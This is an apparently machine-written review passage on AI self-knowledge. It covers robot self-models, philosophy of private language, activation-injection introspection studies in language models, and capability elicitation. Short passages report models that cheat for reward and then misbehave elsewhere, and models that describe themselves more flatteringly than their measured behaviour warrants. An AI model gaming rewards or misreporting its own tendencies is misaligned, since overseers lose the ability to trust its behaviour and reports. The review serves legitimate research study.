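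Explanations helped even when the examples were ambiguous. In another experiment, every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the examples did not show which feature earned the reward. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape in the test, and those that had learned to predict explanations about colour or texture chose by that feature.

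Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of the wand task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model trained only on text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered, while the test depended on the third. Eliciting this ability took some effort. Chinchilla succeeded only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers had also selected the examples by checking which ones worked best on the two familiar features.

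These were small problems with few possible actions and no causal loops, and the agents had exactly the inputs and outputs that each task required. The agents also had to intervene during the test, because observation alone was not enough. Lampinen and colleagues say that learning by acting is often more effective, and they expect models with some active training to develop more reliable strategies than models trained only passively.

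None of these agents had to learn about itself. But an agent that can find out what D does to E by changing D could learn what its own actions do in the same way. A passive learner might therefore finish training with almost no model of its own effects and still form one quickly once it started to act.

### Robots that learn their own bodies

A robot's model of its own body is a self-model whose accuracy engineers can measure in millimetres. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) describes an arm with four joints that learned such a model using one ordinary camera. A neural network takes a point in space and the four joint angles, and predicts whether the arm occupies that point. The system combines many of these predictions into the silhouette that the camera should record, and training reduces the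 difference between this and the real silhouette. That difference is a kind of prediction loss, computed on images instead of words.

Hu and colleagues collected 12,000 images and set aside 2,000 for testing. The trained model let the robot trace a spiral in the air and steer around obstacles without equations from its designers. Hu and colleagues then replaced part of the arm with a bent piece to imitate damage. The predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera's, which showed that something was wrong. Further training on images of the bent arm corrected the model.

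The robot arm produced its own video input by moving through the whole range of its joints, which roboticists call *motor babbling*, and every image came with the joint angles at that moment. It was therefore not a passive observer, although Hu and colleagues compare its learning to a person learning from a mirror and describe the input as brief raw video. The joint angles gave the robot the same kind of information that the walking kitten got from the commands to its own legs. Without them, the video could show the arm's shape and reach, but not what each motor does.

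Unlike a kitten, the robot moved according to a fixed plan that did not depend on anything the model had learned, so the network did not choose its training data. It would have learned just as well from images and joint angles of an identical arm across the room. This suggests that observation can supply nearly all of a body model, as long as the record includes the commands or joint positions along with the images. The result is a model of an arm, which becomes a self-model when the robot uses it to control its own arm.

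Images can also leave a body's measurements uncertain. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a model can fit its images well and still be wrong about how the joints move. They combined images and joint readings with a few direct measurements of the position of the arm's tip. On a real arm with six joints, the median error in the tip's predicted position was 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 millimetres for a calibrated version of the standard model. Joint sensors are not always necessary, though. MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* describes a system that controls a soft robotic hand with no sensors in it, using images of the moving hand from one camera.

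### Does a self need other people?

Cimatti thinks a self needs other people's responses, and he bases this view on Lacan's account of an infant at a mirror. The child sees the image, then turns to the adult holding her, as if to ask whether it is really her. The adult confirms that it is, which the image alone can't do. Frankenstein's creature has no such adult, and Cimatti thinks this prevents the creature from becoming a person, however much he learns.

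Cimatti supports this with section 258 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. He can't define the sign, so he concentrates on the sensation and resolves to use "S" for it. The next time he writes "S", he might be misremembering which sensation he meant, but he has nothing to check his memory against. Whatever seems right to him will count as right, so Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to speak of correctness here.

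Cimatti infers that people can describe themselves only in public words, and that these words always come from others. He therefore thinks the creature could not answer the question "What was I?" alone.

The best reply is that learning a language in private doesn't make it a private language. The creature learns the language that the cottagers speak, whereas the diarist's sign has no use outside his own head. If the creature calls milk *bread*, he is wrong because of how the cottagers use the word, whether or not they know that he exists, and he can discover the mistake by continuing to listen. The grammar of a BabyLM model can likewise be right or wrong by the standard of how people write, even if nobody ever corrected the model.

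Sensations are harder, because the creature can't see anyone else's. But he notices that words bring smiles or sadness to the cottagers' faces, so he can connect a word like *unhappy* with how people look and behave, then apply it to himself when he is in a similar state. Wittgenstein's argument applies only to a word whose use nobody else could check, even in principle. A machine is better placed than Wittgenstein's diarist, because other people can measure what happens inside it.

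The creature also comes to recognise himself without Lacan's adult. When he first sees his reflection in the pool, he can't believe it is his own, but he becomes convinced. Shelley doesn't say how, though he may have noticed that the reflection moved whenever he did. That evidence would come from his own actions and wouldn't require another person. Hu and colleagues note that chimpanzees and orangutans can also recognise themselves in mirrors, though they normally grow up among others of their kind, so they don't show that an animal that had always lived alone could do it.

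Cimatti's argument is stronger about what the creature wants than about what he can know. The creature wants a name and someone's affection, and he can't get either by listening at a wall. But he learns much of the answer to "What was I?" from Victor's journal. The words are another person's, as Cimatti says they must be, but Victor wrote them for himself rather than for the creature.

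## What do language models know about themselves?

A language model's pretraining data can't contain anything like Victor Frankenstein's journal, because people wrote the text before the model existed. The text can only describe similar things, such as earlier chatbots, neural networks in general and science fiction robots.

### Text about AI systems

Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model acts on a description it has seen only in training. In *Taken out of context* (2023), they fine-tuned base models on statements about invented chatbots, such as that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. When later asked a question in English as Pangolin, the model could reply in German, although the prompt did not mention German. This worked only if the training text stated the fact in many different ways.

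The prompt supplied the name Pangolin, so the model did not have to work out which description applied to it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary case by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about AI systems behaving badly made the models behave worse. Extra documents about good behaviour cut the models' misalignment score, a measure of bad behaviour, from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

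Before post-training, these models had only predicted text, so this is good evidence that observation alone can shape how a model behaves. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. An actor who has read many plays about butlers can play one without thinking he is a butler, and a base model may continue a scene with an AI in it in much the same way.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related finding by researchers at Anthropic. Models that learned to cheat for reward in training also started to misbehave in other ways, unless documents written in the style of pretraining text had broken the association between that kind of cheating and bad behaviour. The text a model was trained on apparently determined what its own cheating implied about how it should act elsewhere.

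### Habits that no one named

In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can report their own tendencies. They fine-tuned chatbots on examples of a habit, such as making risky economic decisions or writing code with security holes, without any description of it. The chatbots could still describe the habit when asked about themselves. One that had learned to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

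In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with one of the smallest adjustments that a common fine-tuning method allows. They could largely reproduce it by adding a single fixed list of numbers, or *vector*, to the model's activations. This suggests that fine-tuning may add something like "risky" to the model's processing, which could push the model towards risky choices and also towards the word *risky* when it describes itself. The model would not need to have kept track of its choices to describe itself this way.

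Betley's fine-tuning only required the models to predict examples that someone else had supplied, but the models were not pure observers because they were already chatbots. Post-training may have taught them how to answer questions about themselves.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They gave a model a question and asked it to predict some property of its answer, such as the second letter, instead of answering. They fine-tuned the model to make these predictions and fine-tuned a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself more accurately, which suggests that it had *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that the records did not give the second model.

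However, the models failed to predict several properties of longer answers, which fits the idea that a model makes these predictions by partly working out its answer internally. They had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a user's objection would sway them, and the training did not clearly improve their scores on a broader test of self-knowledge. This training was also further from passive observation than Betley's, because the data came from the model's own answers.

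### Repetition or self-knowledge?

People write about their own habits and feelings, and novelists have written similar descriptions for machines. A model that predicts such text well could talk fluently about itself without having any information about itself. An experimenter could not detect this from the model's wording alone, and so has to vary something else.

One way to test whether a model knows about itself is to ask it to describe AI systems in general as well as itself. If the general description predicts the model's behaviour as well as its self-description does, the self-description need not contain any self-knowledge. The other way is to change the model's activations while leaving the text the same. If its report then changes to match, the model can't merely be repeating what people write.

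Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, took the first approach with nine behavioural tests and models from six companies. One test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, with a separate rate for each academic subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of zero for every subject, so its answers gave no clue to where it was most likely to give in. Blandfort and Pawar scored each method of prediction by how well it correlated with the measured rates, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless:

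| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
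| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions made the models' predictions more accurate, but asking them about themselves rather than about AI agents in general did not. Similarity between the models doesn't explain this, because although they behaved alike on some tests, nearly all of the reliable variation on others was specific to the model. Asking the models about themselves did make their answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate was harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Three recent large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones.

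Blandfort and Pawar think that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text and that nothing in their training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting themselves on the kind of question in the training data. But the fine-tuning also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

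These results can be reconciled with those of Binder and colleagues. A model answering a single question may be able to use information from the computation that produces the answer, but no single computation shows how often the model does something across hundreds of situations. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a more positive result, that the most advanced models do have privileged access to how they would act. It also found that this ability did not transfer easily between tasks.

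A model's reports about itself can be unreliable even for single sentences. A researcher can test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives two sentences, as the BLiMP test does, or by asking it which one is grammatical. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two methods in 21 open models. If a model had access to its own probabilities when answering, its answers should match them better than they match a very similar model's. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models*, the answers showed no such advantage.

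*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Some of its evidence for privileged access comes from models that researchers train to explain another model's activations. These explainers usually work better if they start as copies of the model they explain, which suggests that a model already contains much of what is needed to interpret its own activations.

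### Adding a concept to the activations

A model's report about its current state is hard to check, because the model may have inferred it from text that anyone could read. One example is a report of its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) describes a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, and counts this as a minimal case of introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard, requiring a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The models tested in that paper predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted that of other models.

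Tests based on activations can have the same flaw. In one such test, researchers sort sentences into two groups by the activations they produce in a model, and the model has to learn from examples which sentences belong to which group. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a simple classifier given only the input, before the model had processed it, did at least as well as the model. When they changed the grouping so it no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger group.

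Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoids this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by changing the activations directly. He recorded the activations of Claude models just before they answered a request to talk about a word, such as *dust*, and subtracted their average activations for other words. This gave him a vector that roughly stood for dust. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials, he added the dust vector to the activations while the model processed and answered the question.

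When a thought was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported it and named the right word about 20 percent of the time. Neither model reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted an answer as correct only if the model reported the thought before it wrote the word, because otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own answer. He also tested the injections on unrelated questions whose answer was no, to check whether they simply made the model say yes, and found that they did not.

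Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if the report is accurate and depends on that state directly, not through what the model has already written. The model must also internally register the state as its own before describing it, but his experiments give only indirect evidence of this. He warns that models may invent further details in their answers, such as that a thought felt like an intrusion.

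In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as *bread*, into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model typically called it an accident. If he also added the vector for *bread* to the activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most clearly. They seem to have a limited ability to tell words they produced from words someone else inserted. A model needs this ability to avoid treating its own guesses as an expert's knowledge.

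### Asking after the injection has stopped

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, made the test stricter by removing the vector before they asked about it. Their main model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. The procedure had four steps:

1. They fixed the opening of a conversation in advance, including the model's first reply, so the injection could not change a word of it.
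2. While the model processed this opening, they added a vector to layers 21 to 42. It stood for one of nine concepts: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming or music.
3. They removed the vector but kept the intermediate results that the model had stored for the opening. Language models normally store these to avoid computing them again.
4. They asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message, started its answer with "The answer is", and recorded the probability of *yes* as the next word.

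The conversation was identical with and without an injection, so the only trace of it was in the stored results.

When the prompt described the experiment but did not explain how detection could work, the average probability the model assigned to *yes* was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a passage on how a model can draw on its earlier internal states, followed by the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The average rose to 39.9 percent with an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one.

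To see how the answer formed, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the network's last step, which converts activations into word probabilities, to earlier layers. The probability of *yes* after an injection began rising only around layer 48, well after the injected layers. It approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Someone who read only the model's answers could therefore miss a strong signal. The researchers suggest that post-training may discourage models from claiming unusual abilities, or that the training text rarely shows an AI with this ability, but they did not test either explanation.

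They ran several controls to check that the injection was not just confusing the model. It shifted answers to questions with clear answers, such as whether the Earth is a planet, by less than 0.2 points, and answers to debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, by up to 8 points. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they shifted more than the answer to the question about injection. This result counts most against their interpretation, because it suggests that an injection can also sway answers the model is unsure of. However, random noise of the same strength as the concept vectors raised the probability of *yes* by an average of only 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 points for the concepts.

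In a separate test, the model had to choose the injected concept from a numbered list in shuffled order. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read its choice from layer 62, before the signal faded. With the best prompt, it identified programming 99.9 percent of the time, death 89 percent and truth 86 percent, but it never identified cats or bread. Its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of the roughly 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed to tell nine equally likely concepts apart. Some of the high scores partly reflect a bias towards certain answers. With the prompt that explained detection, the model gave programming 43 percent of the probability on average, whichever concept had been injected. With the prompt that worked best for naming concepts, the model performed at chance when asked whether anything had been injected.

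Explaining how detection could work did not help every model, and it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 percent to 37.9 percent, where guessing would give 50. With the explanation, Llama answered *yes* almost every time, even when there was no injection. The main model's accuracy reached 84 percent when the question was only whether some concept seemed particularly salient and the prompt contained a passage of meaningless Latin filler. It also did about as well when the prompt included a false statement that researchers had altered its weights, so it probably could not identify what they had done to it.

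### Noticing that something is unusual

Other researchers have reproduced Lindsey's result in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54 percent of its coherent answers and Llama in 32 percent, and neither did so in any control trial. But they rarely named the right concept. Qwen's best rate was about 14 percent and Llama's about 13 percent.

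The wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. About three quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Models that partly perceived the injected concept should have guessed something related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess a common, concrete word. Psychologists have similarly claimed that people often notice a change in themselves and then make up a cause.

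Lederman and Mahowald also injected a concept into Qwen and asked whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often as when they asked about Qwen itself, so at those layers the injection seems to have made it say yes to any question of that kind. At other layers, Qwen said yes more often about itself, but it was still suggestible. At one setting, it claimed in 29 percent of its answers to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either of these, so it does seem to detect some of them.

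Singh and colleagues tested whether such models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. They left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought anyway. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

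Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the full sense requires a model to represent its own states as states. They compare this with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside the program gets too large. The rule's reports would be accurate and caused by the internal state, but the program would not be monitoring itself in any interesting sense. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that an unusual prompt also changes the activations, so a model that confuses the two may have access to its state but not to what caused it.

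This seems a fair answer to the claim that the models have no access to their internal states at all. A model's report that something unusual is happening can be introspective in the sense used here, because the internal state causes the report and can't be inferred from the text. But if the model can't say what is unusual or where it came from, we have little reason to trust its longer accounts of why it said something.

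### What base models can report

Every model in these experiments had been through post-training. Lindsey also tested some base models, and none identified injections more often than it raised false alarms. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found the same in open models. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials with one and 42 percent of trials without one.

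Macar and colleagues traced the change to one stage of post-training in OLMo, a model whose developers publish versions from each stage. Training on examples of good replies did not help. The ability appeared with *direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. After a short run of this training, OLMo reported an injection 14 percentage points more often when there was one than when there was not. The difference was about 8 points when they trained the base model directly with this method, and almost zero when they shuffled the labels that marked the better reply. The topic of the pairs made little difference. The replies can come from other models, so the training does not always give a model feedback on its own replies, but each pair includes a judgement of which reply is better, which ordinary text lacks.

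Post-training also seems to reduce detection. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. This is consistent with the idea that chatbots learn to deny having internal states.

Base models are much better at locating a disturbance than at detecting whether there was one. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of them, by setting some to zero at random or adding random noise. Neither change has any meaning, so it could not prompt the model to write a related word. All eight models picked out the disturbed sentence with about 80 percent accuracy or more, and most reached 100 percent at some strength.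 When asked instead which sentence was about animals, they still answered correctly at moderate strengths, so the disturbance was not simply drawing them to one sentence. The base version of OLMo was already above chance.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested this ability at different points in OLMo's pretraining. The model had to identify which of nine sentences had been disturbed, so guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the model was still guessing, although a probe could identify the disturbed sentence from its activations with 98.3 percent accuracy. The finished base model, which had learned only by predicting text, without reward or correction, was right 89.6 percent of the time. That was the best result from the settings they tried. When they disturbed a slightly later layer,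 the same model scored 37.7 percent.

The task may be easier than it sounds. The probe identified the right sentence 37 percent of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. The network's structure therefore carries a trace of the disturbance forward, and the model only has to learn to use it. Predicting text often involves noticing the odd item in a list, and the same skill may be enough here. Rubin and colleagues caution that success at this task does not imply a general ability to inspect internal computation.

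Base models can locate a disturbance but can't reliably say whether there was one, and the type of question may partly explain why. To pick out the disturbed sentence, a model only has to compare sentences, but to answer yes or no it also has to judge how unusual its state must be to count as disturbed. Fornasiere and colleagues found that preference training made OLMo more reluctant to say yes when unsure, without making it less sensitive to the noise. Macar and colleagues give preference training a larger role, because the mechanism they found for detecting injected concepts was missing from base models.

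## How does an unexpressed capability differ from an absent one?

The chat version of Gemma detected injected concepts far more often after Macar and colleagues suppressed its tendency to refuse requests, so it could evidently do more than it had shown. The base version showed no sign of detecting them, which is harder to interpret because a model that lacks an ability can give the same answers as one that has it but doesn't show it.

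### Competence and masked dispositions

Noam Chomsky drew a distinction of this kind in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and *performance*, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion, which also depends on memory, attention and tiredness. Most English speakers cannot understand *The rat the cat the dog chased bit died* when they first hear it. With a pencil and a few minutes, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. They learned no new grammar in those minutes, so they must have known the rule already and failed at first because they could not hold the unfinished clauses in memory.

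Philosophers have met the same problem with much simpler things. A glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it would not break if someone struck it, so fragility can't be defined simply as breaking when struck. Philosophers say that the packing *masks* the glass's disposition to break. A test can also show a disposition that was absent beforehand. To check whether a wire is live, someone can touch it with a conductor and see whether current flows. C. B. Martin (1994) imagined a device, the *electro-fink*, that detects the conductor's touch and instantly makes a dead wire live, so the test produces a current although the wire was dead until then.

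Training a chatbot to refuse certain requests can mask an ability, much as foam masks fragility. Retraining can create the ability being tested for, as Martin's device does. For example, a model that solves chemistry problems after researchers fine-tune it on thousands of them may have lacked that ability before.

### What it takes for a model to be able to do something

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) propose a definition of capability for machine learning models based on an old idea, that a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. It isn't clear that a model tries to do anything, so they replace trying with a condition on what best explains its output. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions such as a suitable prompt, its output is reliably correct when the best explanation of that output is that it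 is directed at the task.

They suggest checking the explanation by varying the question. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, and replacing the symbol with *plus* should not. A model instructed to say 57 whatever the question fails the first check. A model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 may also say 57, but it will probably fail the second.

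This excludes lucky guesses and memorised answers. It also means a refusal doesn't count against a model, because a refusal is not an attempt at the task. Harding and Sharadin warn, however, that the evidence becomes weaker if the model attempts only a few questions. The check does not suit tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input ought to change the output.

A model that succeeds only after retraining is a harder case for the definition. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters. Retraining changes the parameters, so it produces a different model, and that model's success does not show that the original could do the task. This seems right for the model that practised on thousands of chemistry problems. But suppose a developer has trained a model to answer chemistry questions wrongly under every prompt, and retraining on ten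 correct answers completely undoes this. Their account implies that the original model lacked the ability, although ten examples can't have taught it chemistry.

The definition also seems too generous about prompts. If a prompt contains a textbook chapter the model has never seen, and the model answers questions from it, the model counts as able to answer them. How much a weight change or a prompt could have taught the model matters more than whether the weights changed.

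### The cost of elicitation

*Elicitation* is the attempt to bring out the best performance a model can give. The simplest method is a plain request. A more careful prompt or repeated attempts take a little more effort, a few training examples take more still, and full training on the task takes the most.

A request is sometimes enough to reveal a capability that a machine has not expressed. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) had three chatbots write 300 stories and pieces of advice about people with problems, and found no solutions that lacked a proper cause, such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence. When the prompt asked for examples of such solutions, the chatbots supplied them in 80 to 87 percent of trials. These figures are rough, because Shigemura was the only judge of the texts and had not planned the second set of trials in advance. Listing miracles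 is also easier than building a story around one. Still, the absence of miracles from the 300 texts plainly does not show that the chatbots had never read about any.

Success after a few training examples is more ambiguous, because a few examples can be enough to teach an easy task. A model might learn to answer in capital letters from a handful of examples, even if it had never seen text in capitals. The number of examples means little until we know how many a model without the capability would need.

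Hermann Ebbinghaus dealt with the human version of this problem in the 1880s. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and measured how much less work it took him to learn them again. We can do something similar for a model. Let N be the number of training examples it needs to reach some level of success, and N₀ the number that a comparable model needs if it has never met the material. The saving is

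$$1 - \frac{N}{N_0}$$

If the model needs 50 examples to perform the task and the comparison model needs 5,000, the saving is 99 percent. The 50 examples can have supplied only a small part of the model's ability, so the capability was present but unexpressed. If both models need 50, the saving is zero and the capability was absent, since the same examples were enough to teach the task to a model without it. The study of Korean adoptees used the same principle by giving the same training to people who had never heard Korean. Many savings will fall between these extremes, which suggests that a model can have part of a capability.

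A model that has read only Portuguese will learn Spanish much faster than one that has read only Chinese, but that doesn't show it already knew Spanish. To test that, researchers should compare its learning speed with that of another model that has read Portuguese but no Spanish. Ideally, the two models have the same size, design and training, apart from the material in question. Researchers can arrange this with small models, but retraining a large commercial model without one subject would be extremely expensive, so they usually have to guess how the comparison model would perform.

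The same comparison works for prompts. A chemistry textbook chapter in the prompt helps a model that has never studied chemistry about as much as one that has, so success with the chapter reveals little about what the model already knew. The prompt "think step by step" contains no chemistry, so if adding it lets a model solve a chemistry problem, the model already had the chemistry knowledge it needed.

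### One success in a hundred attempts

Repeated attempts also teach a model nothing, as long as its weights stay the same and it does not see its earlier answers. If it solves a problem on a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 1 percent of independent attempts at a problem has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. With 300 attempts, the chance rises to 95 percent. A test that allowed only one attempt would nearly always record a failure, even though the model could solve the problem given enough attempts. Researchers call the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts its *pass@k*.

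A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for language models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average, so with 1,024 attempts at each problem it would solve about 64 percent of them. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every token at random. It has some chance of writing any proof ever published, but nobody would say it can do mathematics.

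Somebody also has to find the correct answer among the failures. This may be easy for a computer program, because the user can run it. But if a model gives one right diagnosis in a hundred and can't identify it, the extra attempts don't help the patient. A person who picks out the right diagnosis using an answer key is supplying information the model lacks.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

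Many recent models learn to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out a solution and gets a reward if the final answer is right. This training raises scores on mathematics and programming tests, sometimes by a lot. If it only brings out what the base model could already do, that ability came from predicting other people's text, without any feedback.

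Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts.

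An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 82% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The training has made the model far more useful, but the model no longer solves problem B, which it used to solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues saw something similar in one of their training runs. The model's success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but the share it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find solutions it could already reach more often, but also makes it lose some others. The trained models' answers were also less varied, but that explains only part of the loss.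 When Yue and colleagues made the trained model choose its words more randomly, to match the base model's variety, it still fell behind the base model.

Yue and colleagues considered whether the models had reached correct answers by guessing. A program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and the programming results followed the same pattern as the mathematics. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had sound solutions to five of six problems and the trained model to four of six. They also report that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

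The mathematics results are most relevant to passive learning because those experiments started from a base model. In the programming and visual tests, Yue and colleagues started from models that had already had some post-training. They also gave the base models no worked examples, although these models often produced badly formatted text or nonsense. A better prompt might therefore have reduced the number of attempts the base models needed.

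*Distillation*, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. Distillation is closer to passive observation than reinforcement learning is, because the small model only predicts text it did not help produce. In this comparison, training on a stronger model's solutions added abilities, while feedback mostly brought out existing ones. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned partly from feedback, so observation alone did not produce everything the small model learned.

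The dispute that followed is partly about what counts as a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds, one for problems that a model has practically no chance of solving and one for problems it solves reliably. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts may lie between them. Yue and colleagues would say that the base model can already solve it, while anyone who requires reliability would say that training which raises the success rate to 90 percent has given the model a capability it lacked.

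These two answers can differ greatly on problems with many steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. It will complete all ten about 0.6 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). If training raises its success on each step to 95 percent, it will complete the whole solution about 60 percent of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

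Others claim to have found abilities that the base model did not have under either standard. Mingjie Liu and colleagues, in *ProRL* (2025), ran reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They report that the base model failed on some tasks however many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the same position. A curriculum, which here means training problems arranged by difficulty, could help with problems the model rarely or never solves. A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because every attempt earns the same reward of zero. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts and makes eight attempts at each problem, the chance that any of them earns a reward is 0.8 percent. Practice on easier problems can raise the success rate until rewards on the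 harder ones are common enough to learn from.

Liu's result is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found, because they tested particular training runs and left open whether longer ones would overtake the base model. Reinforcement learning seems to begin by making existing abilities easier to use, and may add new ones if it goes on long enough. Even then, much of the resulting ability probably comes from pretraining. A comparable model pretrained without mathematics would hardly ever earn a reward, so the same reinforcement learning would teach it very little.

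### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A model may hold a piece of information and fail to use it for a task other than the one it was trained on. For example, in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about many celebrities and their parents. When given a celebrity, such as Tom Cruise, GPT-4 correctly named his mother or father 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it correctly named the celebrity child only 33 percent of the time.

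Andrew Lampinen, who led the earlier work on agents that learned to experiment by watching an expert, thinks this is one instance of a general weakness. In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue that neural networks learn what their training task requires but usually fail to store other information in a form that other tasks can use. Psychologists credited Tolman's rats with the ability to store such information for later use.

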